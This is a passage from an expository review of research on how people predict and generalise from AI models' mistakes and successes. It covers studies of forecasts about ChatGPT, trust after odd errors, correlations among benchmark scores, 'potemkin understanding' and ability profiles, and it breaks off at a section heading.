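People find it hard to predict a model's mistakes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites Carlini's finding that people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance. It also cites other work in which predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. Rambachan suggested in MIT's account that people may improve as they gain experience with language models.

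Users could also be taught directly which questions a model tends to get wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for kinds of question that users could learn not to give a model. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required, and picked out the skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, excluding one with zero accuracy, and they accounted for 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%. Warning users about these skills would therefore have covered a much smaller share of the better model's errors.

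In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, people who learned a model's failure patterns got better at predicting when it would go wrong. The answers they reached together with the model did not show a similar gain in accuracy. The researchers point out that someone can correctly decide not to trust a model with a problem and still be unable to solve it.

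## Experiments on easy mistakes and hard successes

Participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues lost confidence in a language model when it got an easy question wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this kind of reaction in three experiments, to test whether people expect a machine to struggle with the same things people do, and whether this expectation leads them to use it badly.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

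The prediction study used the 414 school mathematics questions on which ChatGPT 3.5 had failed about a fifth of the time at every level of human difficulty. Difficulty was the share of adults who got a question wrong, based on about 41 answers per question. In late 2023, 911 people each solved ten of the questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Accurate forecasts earned a small bonus, and neither group knew about the other.

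For each extra percentage point of difficulty, people lowered their forecasts by 0.65 points for a human and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest. Their average forecast of 80% was close to its actual score of 82%, but they overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones.

Participants' confidence was therefore a poor guide to which questions ChatGPT would answer correctly. When they were 10 points more confident that a person would answer correctly, people's success rate was 5.8 points higher. For ChatGPT, the same increase in confidence corresponded to a success rate only 0.6 points higher.

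The slope for ChatGPT could be gentler because participants thought it was better at mathematics than most people, rather than because they projected human difficulty onto it less. Someone who expects an agent to do well at everything has less reason to lower her forecast for a hard question. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people, the slope was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. But selecting people with high forecasts tends to flatten the slope by itself, so this comparison is inconclusive.

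How much projection misleads people also depends on the machine. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same questions to Google's Bard, its success rate fell by about 0.3 points for each point of difficulty, close to the drop people had expected from ChatGPT. Anyone who assumed that the questions people find hard are also hard for Bard would have been roughly right, but might still have overrated it, because it got only about three-quarters of the easiest questions right.

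### One mistake or one success

In the next part of the study, participants predicted the result on one very hard question, saw how ChatGPT or a person had done on a different question, and then predicted the first result again. This second question was either easy or hard, and the answer to it was either right or wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux estimated how much the change in forecasts depended on difficulty. Multiplying their estimates by the average gap between the easy and hard questions gives the size of the effects.

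| Comparison | Forecasts about ChatGPT | Forecasts about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rise after a success on a hard question instead of an easy one | 13 points | 16 points |
| Extra fall after a mistake on an easy question instead of a hard one | 5 points | 11 points |

Both results for ChatGPT fit the ability model, in which hard successes and easy mistakes are the most informative. But hard successes made a bigger difference than easy mistakes, even though people usually remember a chatbot for its absurd mistakes.

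The study measured changes in belief only for hard questions. Its preregistered plan, *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), explained that forecasts for ChatGPT on easy questions already averaged over 90%, leaving little room for them to rise. This makes the result for successes harder to interpret. A participant who saw ChatGPT solve a hard question may have expected it to solve another simply because the two were similar, without forming any view of its general ability.

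A mistake on an easy question lowered people's forecasts for a hard question more than a mistake on a hard question did. If people had relied on similarity alone, the opposite would have happened. The result for mistakes is therefore better evidence that people were judging ability than the result for successes, even though the effect was smaller. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may both judge ability and rely on similarity, in which case the two tendencies would work against each other after a mistake and reinforce each other after a success.

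### Morgan and the black box

The delegation study tested making the machine seem less human as a possible remedy. Participants assigned each of 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI system. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each kind. After each assignment, participants saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they decided who should do ten more problems of each kind, and the best plan was to use the AI only for the hard ones.

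Some participants worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose sample answer appeared on the screen as if someone were typing it. The instructions used the active voice to describe what Morgan did. The other participants worked with the same system, but it was called a "black box", and the instructions used the passive voice and left out anything that suggested a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The black-box group was also more likely to choose the best plan (73%) than the Morgan group (55%).

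These groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the first result rests on about 20 people in one group and 9 in the other. The true difference could plausibly be from 4 to 35 percentage points. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer participants also gave the black box everything, but no more of them chose the best plan, so some must have chosen other poor plans instead. Many people in that sample had misjudged which problems people found harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux told the second sample that one kind came from grade school and the other from high school.

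The name, logo, typing effect and grammar all changed together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The label "black box" also implies that people can't see how the system works, which may make them cautious. Before seeing any results, participants expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and the black box 75%. The difference in their final decisions remained when Dreyfuss and Raux allowed for these expectations.

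The earlier sample contains more direct evidence about generalisation. At the start, participants who rated Morgan 10 points higher on easy problems also rated it about 4.5 points higher on hard ones, compared with 1.5 points for the black box. People apparently saw the black box's abilities on easy and hard problems as more separate, though participants who were more enthusiastic about Morgan in general could also have rated it higher on both.

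Participants could also have given Morgan too much work without projecting human difficulty onto it. On average, they gave it about 14 of the 30 easy problems and people the other 16. With so few results, the observed gap between the two success rates has a standard error of about 16 points, larger than the true gap of 12. By the end, participants estimated that Morgan solved 71% of the easy problems and people 72%, so they had little reason to prefer either.

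Nor was over-adoption the most expensive mistake. The expected number of correct answers in the final 20 problems was

AI for hard problems only: 10 × 0.78 + 10 × 0.66 = 14.4

AI for everything: 20 × 0.66 = 13.2

people for everything: 10 × 0.78 + 10 × 0.23 = 10.1.

Delegating too much to the AI reduced the number of correct answers by 1.2, and refusing to use it at all reduced it by 4.3. A remedy for over-delegation could therefore do more harm than over-delegation itself if it made people wary of the AI altogether.

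### Useless answers about parenting

Dreyfuss and Raux ran their field study with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org. Dewey matches each user's question against a set of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of useless answers to the same request, in which one misunderstanding was more reasonable than the other. For example, when two users asked for the best car seat, one got advice about brands of baby food and the other was told where in the car to install the seat.

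In August 2024, 905 Americans who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive read three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. After the first useless answer, people shown the less reasonable mistakes estimated Dewey's chance of answering a random question correctly at about 14 percentage points lower than people shown the more reasonable ones. At the end, everyone could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. In the group shown the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% in the other group. Only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second used Dewey within three weeks.

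Dreyfuss and Raux think the extra loss of trust is misplaced, because most of Dewey's answers are useful and a strange mistake doesn't necessarily mean that it makes many. But a human could also make the less reasonable mistakes. Other parents estimated how likely a reasonable person was to misunderstand in the same way, and in four of the five pairs their average estimates were 16% to 20% for the less reasonable answer and 23% to 33% for the more reasonable one.

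The two answers in a pair may not have been equally useless either. In the same four pairs, parents rated the more reasonable answer as slightly more useful. Each difference could be due to chance, but all four were in the same direction, and real differences would have been easy to miss with only about 26 ratings per answer. Dreyfuss and Raux allowed for usefulness in their analysis, so usefulness probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

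In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could train a model to maximise the quality of its answers while giving extra weight to avoiding the mistakes that damage trust most. This would help a reliable system keep its users, but an unreliable system would look better than it was if all its mistakes seemed reasonable.

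### Paying to use a diagram tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but their main result did not confirm this. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

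Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects to succeed half the time and cares only about average winnings should bid 25 cents.

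The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after easy mistakes and 25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The standard error was about 1 cent, so the true difference probably lies between −1 and 3 cents. Each cent corresponds to 2 percentage points in the expected chance of success, so easy mistakes could have lowered expectations by up to about 6 points more than hard ones. The 5-point effect in the mathematics study falls within that range.

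The experiments also gave people different evidence. Participants in the mathematics study saw a single result. Those who saw the diagram tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, and in the ability model these results pull in opposite directions. Suppose again that strong agents succeed on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, weak agents on 70% and 20%, and that half of all agents are strong. The odds that an agent is strong are then

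after an easy mistake and a hard success: (5/30) × (70/20) = 0.58

after a hard mistake and an easy success: (30/80) × (95/70) = 0.51.

These odds correspond to chances of 37% and 34%. After a mistake alone, the chances were 14% if it was easy and 27% if it was hard, so the difference shrinks from 13 percentage points to 3 once the observer also sees the successes. In the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, the difference disappears completely, because if two agents attempt the same tasks, only the number of successes matters for estimating their ability.

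People who reason as Dreyfuss and Raux describe should therefore have bid about the same in both groups, so the result is not evidence against projection. A sharper test would compare bids for simple and complex new diagrams separately, because averaging them can hide how they differ. Someone who has learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, while someone who still relies on human difficulty would do the reverse.

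Other differences may have made easy mistakes less shocking in this experiment. About 9% of adults got the easy mathematics questions wrong, compared with 77% for the hard ones. The diagrams shown at the start had three to seven parts, and most adults could probably draw any of them given enough time. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so their bids depended partly on how well they thought they could write them.

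Familiarity with AI may also matter. Only 24% of the people who made forecasts about ChatGPT in 2023 had ever interacted with AI. In the diagram experiment, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy mistakes than after five hard ones, while the others did not. This fits the prediction that projection weakens as people learn about machines. However, Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, and it measured how much people followed AI in the media, not how much they used it.

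Another explanation they offer is that people may accept a pattern of mistakes unlike a person's as long as they can see it clearly. People don't mind, for example, that a calculator can't hold a conversation. The pattern was easy to spot in their experiment because the diagrams came roughly in order of complexity, with all the mistakes at one end. They propose repeating the experiment with mistakes that are harder to predict.

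Easy mistakes did lower participants' stated expectations of AI more than hard mistakes did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test was only for a difference in the predicted direction, and a test for a difference in either direction would have missed the usual 5% threshold. The questions were also about AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", so participants may have thought slightly less of AI as a whole without changing their view of the tool in front of them.

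### Mistakes that people miss

Participants in most of these experiments learned for certain whether an answer was right. Ordinary users often have to work this out themselves, which is much easier when the question is easy. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) gave 225 people 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a jacket or a laptop, each with a label naming one of the two products. Participants judged whether each label was right and later estimated how many of the labels had been right.

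The researchers had sorted the sentences by how well earlier readers could classify them. "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" was easy, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" was impossible. They did not tell participants how difficult a sentence was, or who or what had produced the labels. In three of the groups, 8 of the 30 labels were wrong, but the mistakes were in different kinds of sentence in each group.

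| Where the eight mistakes were | Labels that participants accepted | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% | 73% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% | 73% |

Mistakes on easy sentences lowered the estimates most, but participants did not give them extra weight. They estimated an accuracy of 66% after accepting 64% of the labels, so they had roughly counted the mistakes they noticed. When the mistakes were on impossible sentences, participants accepted 67% of the labels on those sentences, though only 20% were correct. Some said they had agreed with the label when in doubt.

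People could overrate a machine on hard tasks because they miss its mistakes there, without assuming anything about how its abilities go together. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, but she will notice if it gets her age wrong. If she counts only the mistakes she notices, she will think the chatbot more reliable on legal questions than it is. She may also underrate it, because people sometimes reject correct answers. Papenmeier and colleagues found that participants rated a perfect set of labels as less accurate when some of the sentences were hard to classify.

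### Blaming one system for another's failure

When one system fails, people can also think less of systems that weren't involved. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government benefits. In one study, people read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of home care. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

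On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for another algorithm and 4.84 for another person. The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a separate study, the gap did not depend on participants' scores on a 16-question quiz about AI.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. Participants did rate algorithms as more similar. Telling participants that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, shrank the gap from 0.89 points to 0.19. The gap disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

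The effect of the message about contractors suggests that general distrust of algorithms was not the whole explanation, since people who just disliked algorithms should have kept disliking them despite the message. But the message came close to telling participants not to generalise. Everyone in the benefit studies read about a failure, so the results don't show how much reading about it changed their expectations.

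Such inferences can cause practical harm. Parents and pregnant women who read about mistakes made by another state's algorithm were less willing to apply for family benefits if their own state used one. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", they averaged 3.97, compared with 2.93 for those who read about a person's mistakes. Some of them might give up money they were entitled to because of an error in another state's software.

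Longoni and colleagues think people are probably wrong to believe that government algorithms are all alike, because agencies buy them from different contractors or build their own. Generalising from one chatbot to another is sometimes correct, because companies often build their products on the same language model. A mistake by a bank's chatbot may therefore be good evidence about a shop's. But customers who see two brand names may still trust the second chatbot after losing trust in the first.

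## Whether abilities go together in machines

People expect a machine that succeeds at one task to do well at related ones, but whether they are right depends on which abilities occur together in machines. Researchers have tested this by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as mental tests, then checking whether the scores show a positive manifold (positive correlations among all the tests), as people's scores do.

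### A common factor across models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, history and law. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face in March 2024, then discarded models that were close copies of others. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

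Later analyses found a pattern at least as strong. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations, each a model run at a particular effort setting, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same leaderboard, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for models released up to 2025.

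| Analysis | Models with complete scores | Tests | Variation explained by the leading factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different statistical methods. But a simple formula shows where such high figures come from. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the leading component accounts for this share of the variation:

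share = [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*] / *k*.

The benchmarks in Zhu's data had an average correlation of 0.79. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%, close to the 79% Zhu found. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the share would be 1/12, or 8%.

By this measure, generalising from one score to another is safer for language models than for people. In the earlier IQ example, where a correlation of 0.5 gave a forecast of 107.5, a correlation of 0.79 would give about 112. Zhu also tested prediction directly, using four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or require a model to use tools over several steps. On average, models' mean scores on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in their scores on each of the four.

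Some of this strength comes from the tests themselves. Ilić and Gignac point out that benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer before tiring, so the scores are unusually precise. When they used only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also fairly similar, and none measured spatial ability.

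Even so, scores on similar tests were not always strongly correlated. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of questions that Ilić and Gignac took from the same elementary mathematics benchmark. Both sets were short, which lowers a correlation, but correcting for this with the reliabilities they report raises it only to about 0.44. Someone going by the name "elementary mathematics" would have expected a much higher correlation.

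Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a more permissive rule for keeping factors and extracted eight from the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. That paper calls its analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". A common factor summarises how scores vary together but does not show that the models share a single mental capacity.

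### Differences in age and size

A strong correlation between tests can arise simply because the sample mixes old and new models. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 on one test and 30 and 20 on another, while two new models score 70 and 80 on the first and 80 and 70 on the second. Within each generation, the model that is better at one test is worse at the other. But the correlation across all four models is 0.92, because both new models score much higher than both old ones on both tests.

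Krakauer makes this point about the published benchmarks, and Zhu tried to measure the effect. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share of the variation the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no fall, and a large common factor remained.

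Size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average fell to 0.48 once he allowed for each model's size, measured by its number of parameters (adjustable numbers), and some pairs of tasks then had slightly negative correlations. Size does not explain the whole pattern, though, because 0.48 is still about the average correlation between mental tests in people.

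Krakauer suggests that the common factor may be weakening as developers train models for particular kinds of reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and even unrelated scores from so few would give a leading component that accounts for at least a third of the variation, and usually much more. Zhu's figures from July 2026 show no sign that the factor has disappeared.

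These results support some everyday inferences better than others. A company that replaces a three-year-old model with a current one can reasonably expect better performance at nearly everything, since newer models score higher on most tests. A buyer comparing two models released in the same month has less reason to assume that the one with the higher mathematics score will also write better contracts.

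### A perfect correlation and a wrong forecast

Even a perfect correlation between tests would not justify expecting a machine to have the abilities of a person with the same score.

| Test-taker | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 |
| Model C | 80 | 30 |
| Person | 70 | 70 |

The models' scores on the two tests have a correlation of 1, because each model's second score is half its first score, minus 10. Model C beats the person by 10 points on the first test. An observer who sees it as a slightly better version of the person will expect it to score about 80 on the second, but it scores 30. Under the same formula, a model would need 160 points on the first test to match the person on the second, and the maximum is 100.

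A correlation misses this gap because it ignores how high the scores are. In standard deviations from each test's average, the three models score −1, 0 and 1 on both tests, so these scores don't show that the second test is much harder for every model.

Someone who has seen many models take both tests can use the correlation to predict scores very accurately, for example that a model with 70 on the first test will score 25 on the second. But most people have never compared models, and know only how scores go together in people. The common factor shows that models can be ranked fairly consistently, while Brooks worries about people inferring that a machine that matches a person at one thing will match them at another.

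*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports July 2026 results on 85 questions about pictures, such as how many tangled loops or separate regions a picture contains. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% correctly. Claude Fable 5 was among the strongest models on reasoning and coding leaderboards but answered only 3.5% correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

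The analyses of common factors could not have revealed this weakness, because they can only show how the tested abilities go together. Ilić and Gignac used text-only tests, and Zhu left the leaderboard's one benchmark with pictures out of the main analysis because too few models had a score on it.

### Defining a concept and using it

Researchers can also test whether a single model has the abilities that usually accompany a success in people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that correctly define a concept can also use it. GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme but, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

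Mancoridis and colleagues begin by explaining why exams work for people. Nobody can check whether a student would classify every possible poem correctly as a haiku or not, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define the form incorrectly and also make mistakes when writing one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore detect nearly every misunderstanding a person is likely to have.

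They express this with an interpretation *f*, a rule that sorts examples into correct and incorrect uses of a concept. Let *f*\* be the right interpretation, *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people might hold, and *S* a small set of test questions. The test works for people if, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

*f* agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* → *f* = *f*\*.

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. A machine that can hold interpretations outside *F*ₕ may answer every keystone question correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.

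They conclude that a human test is valid for machines only if machines misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This is slightly stronger than their mathematics requires. A machine could have misunderstandings that no person has, and the test would still be valid as long as each one led to a wrong answer. But nobody designed the usual exams to catch such misunderstandings, so researchers have to check whether the exams do.

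In the main experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave the models three kinds of task that used the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | about 27% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
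| Change an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 40% |

The paper gives the first figure as 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 1. Readers who read 0.55 as an ordinary error rate will think the models failed twice as often as they did.

A second experiment tested whether models applied concepts consistently. Each model produced an example meant either to fit a concept or not to fit it, then judged that example in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained for reasoning, did so less than 2% of the time. These contradictions show that at least some models were inconsistent, and had not just learned a different but stable meaning.

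Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few to show whether models use a concept better when they can define it. The results therefore don't show how much a correct definition should raise expectations of a model's other abilities. Mancoridis and colleagues also judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they didn't report human scores on the same tasks. People may show a similar gap, since students can recite definitions they can't apply, and writing a poem in a given rhyme scheme is harder than explaining the scheme.

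The researchers thought a definition alone might be too easy a test, so in a further analysis they counted a model as passing only if it also classified several examples correctly. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on later examples. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the rates describe models that developers have since replaced. The argument about human tests doesn't depend on the rates, and applies to any machine that makes mistakes people don't.

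### Different questions about the same data

Defining a concept and applying it are different activities, but Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, kept the activity and the subject matter the same and changed only what the model had to predict. They used 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. The model saw one row with one entry missing and estimated it. With a table of hospital patients, for instance, one task might be to predict who will return within 30 days, and another who is older than average.

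The researchers created 316 tasks by hiding different columns in the tables, and measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). Many tables had some tasks on which GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.9 and others on which it scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. Only 19% of the variation in its scores was between tables, and the other 81% was between tasks from the same table.

If GPT-4o-mini did one standard deviation better than average on one task, the best forecast for another task from the same table was only about 0.19 standard deviations above average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 0.13. A hospital that tested either model on one question about its patients would have learned very little about how well the model would answer another question.

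However, much of the variation came from the tasks, because some columns are hard for anyone to predict from the others. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each model's score by that of a conventional prediction program trained on the correct answers. The share of variation that lay between tables then rose to 53% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama. The models had areas of relative strength, but the accuracy a user gets still depends on how hard each task is.

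The study had no human participants, so it cannot show that people's abilities would have gone together better. A doctor who is good at predicting which patients will return might still be bad at guessing some other fact about them. Ren and colleagues found a better clue to a model's success on a task than its success on a neighbouring one. Models tended to do worse when they gave nearly the same estimate for every row. Across the 31 original tasks, the spread of GPT-4o's estimates accounted for about 60% of the variation in its success, and a user can measure this spread without knowing the right answers.

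### Whether machines still fail at what people find easy

A system has an uneven ability profile when it succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at tasks they find easy. The best-known examples come from older models, but research published in November 2026 shows that the pattern persists in a milder form. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google wrote 544 elementary questions, some with pictures, and gave them to 18 models. One question asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them.

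The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored only 19%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

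A fall this large doesn't necessarily mean that the best models lack an ability. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries will succeed on all four only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Each of the top five models also succeeded at least once on every group of related questions. Their mistakes look more like unreliable performance than missing ability, though the difference may not matter to a user who needs the right answer every time.

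The questions are also not a fair sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to people. The models in that first round date from the first half of 2026. Error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower, and the exam can't show whether models fail more often at easy tasks than at hard ones. To find that out, researchers have to compare people and machines on the same questions.

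Such comparisons give different results for different kinds of task. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulty estimated from models' answers with human measures, such as experts' ratings, and found little or no positive relationship in most sets of questions. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), over 80% of people found some words, such as "data" and "papa", that models missed more than 92% of the time.

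*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combined earlier studies of models grading short written answers, reports a similar result. Models were not reliably worse at grading the questions on which human graders disagreed with each other. Disagreement among graders may reflect a vague marking scheme more than difficulty, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of right and wrong answers.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that people did steadily worse on trivia questions in French as the questions went from beginner to expert level. On the six topics that were hardest for models, the models scored close to chance at every level. The researchers had chosen these topics because the models did badly on them, so the scores had little room to fall further. Only five people took part. Still, the result suggests that a model that misses an expert question about a topic may not know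 the basics either, whereas a person usually would.

Other evidence points the other way. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of sentence by how well people and models understood them. The ranking for o4-mini correlated at 0.93 with the human ranking, and among models that anyone can download, larger ones generally came closer to people than smaller ones. The main difference was that models had particular trouble with garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat," which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation.

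*The Shared Word* (2026) reports that language models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles that people got wrong in all three attempts and 47% of those that people got right in all three. Someone who assumed that the same puzzles are hard for people and for the model would have ranked the puzzles by their difficulty for the model roughly correctly.

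Someone making the same assumption would have badly underrated a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that no human attempt had solved, though an observer who saw those attempts fail might have concluded that no machine could solve them either. As with the three imaginary models, people can't tell how well a machine will do on tasks just from knowing which ones are harder.

Other models' performance may be a better guide than people's to which tasks will be hard for a model. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* found that models resembled each other in which word puzzles were hard for them more than any of them resembled people, although the two comparisons used somewhat different measures. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama tended to do well on the same prediction tasks, with a correlation of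 about 0.7. Someone who has used one chatbot a lot may therefore have some idea where another will fail.

This has limits even among the best models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 programming tasks. The scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. On 14 tasks their scores differed by 40 points or more, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Users who switched between them would have to learn some of the new model's weaknesses afresh.

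### Ability profiles

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues propose predicting a model's success on a new task by comparing what the task requires with what the model can do. They point out that one can't tell from DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on a mathematics competition whether it will solve a particular problem, even if one knows that the problem is very easy or very hard.

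Their method has four steps:

1. Write 18 scales that describe what a question demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains.
2. Have a language model rate each question on every scale, using written descriptions and examples of each level.
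3. Give a large set of rated questions to the model under test, and plot how often it succeeds at each level of demand. The curves yield 18 ability levels, which together form its profile.
4. Rate a new question in the same way and compare its demands with the profile.

A question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from a set of statements might be rated level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. On this approach, a machine's success on the puzzle gives no direct reason to expect it to answer the question about Sally correctly.

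The researchers illustrate the comparison with a shorter profile of four abilities, in which a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail, because the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. An observer who thought in terms of general ability would probably predict success, since the model's levels average 2.25 and the question's requirements average only 1.25. The model's strength in the third ability raises its average but does not help with this question.

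There are more accurate ways to forecast success than simply comparing levels. The researchers also trained a separate program to predict success from the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Across 15 models and 63 tasks, its forecasts were better than those of programs that used the text of the question, especially for kinds of task and benchmarks it had not been trained on.

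The profiles also show that some abilities go together in machines. Models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Models that wrote out long chains of reasoning were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, and also at questions about people's thoughts and social situations. Someone who assumed that a "reasoning model" would be good at mathematics but socially inept would have underestimated its social abilities.

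An ability profile still depends on people choosing the right scales. The researchers chose abilities that people can understand, drawing partly on human psychology, and a model could fail because of something that none of the 18 scales describes. If defining a rhyme scheme and writing a rhyme received the same ratings, for instance, the method would predict the same result for both and miss the failure that Mancoridis and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The published profiles cover models from early 2025 and before, so each newer model would need its own profile.

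## How benchmark results have been read

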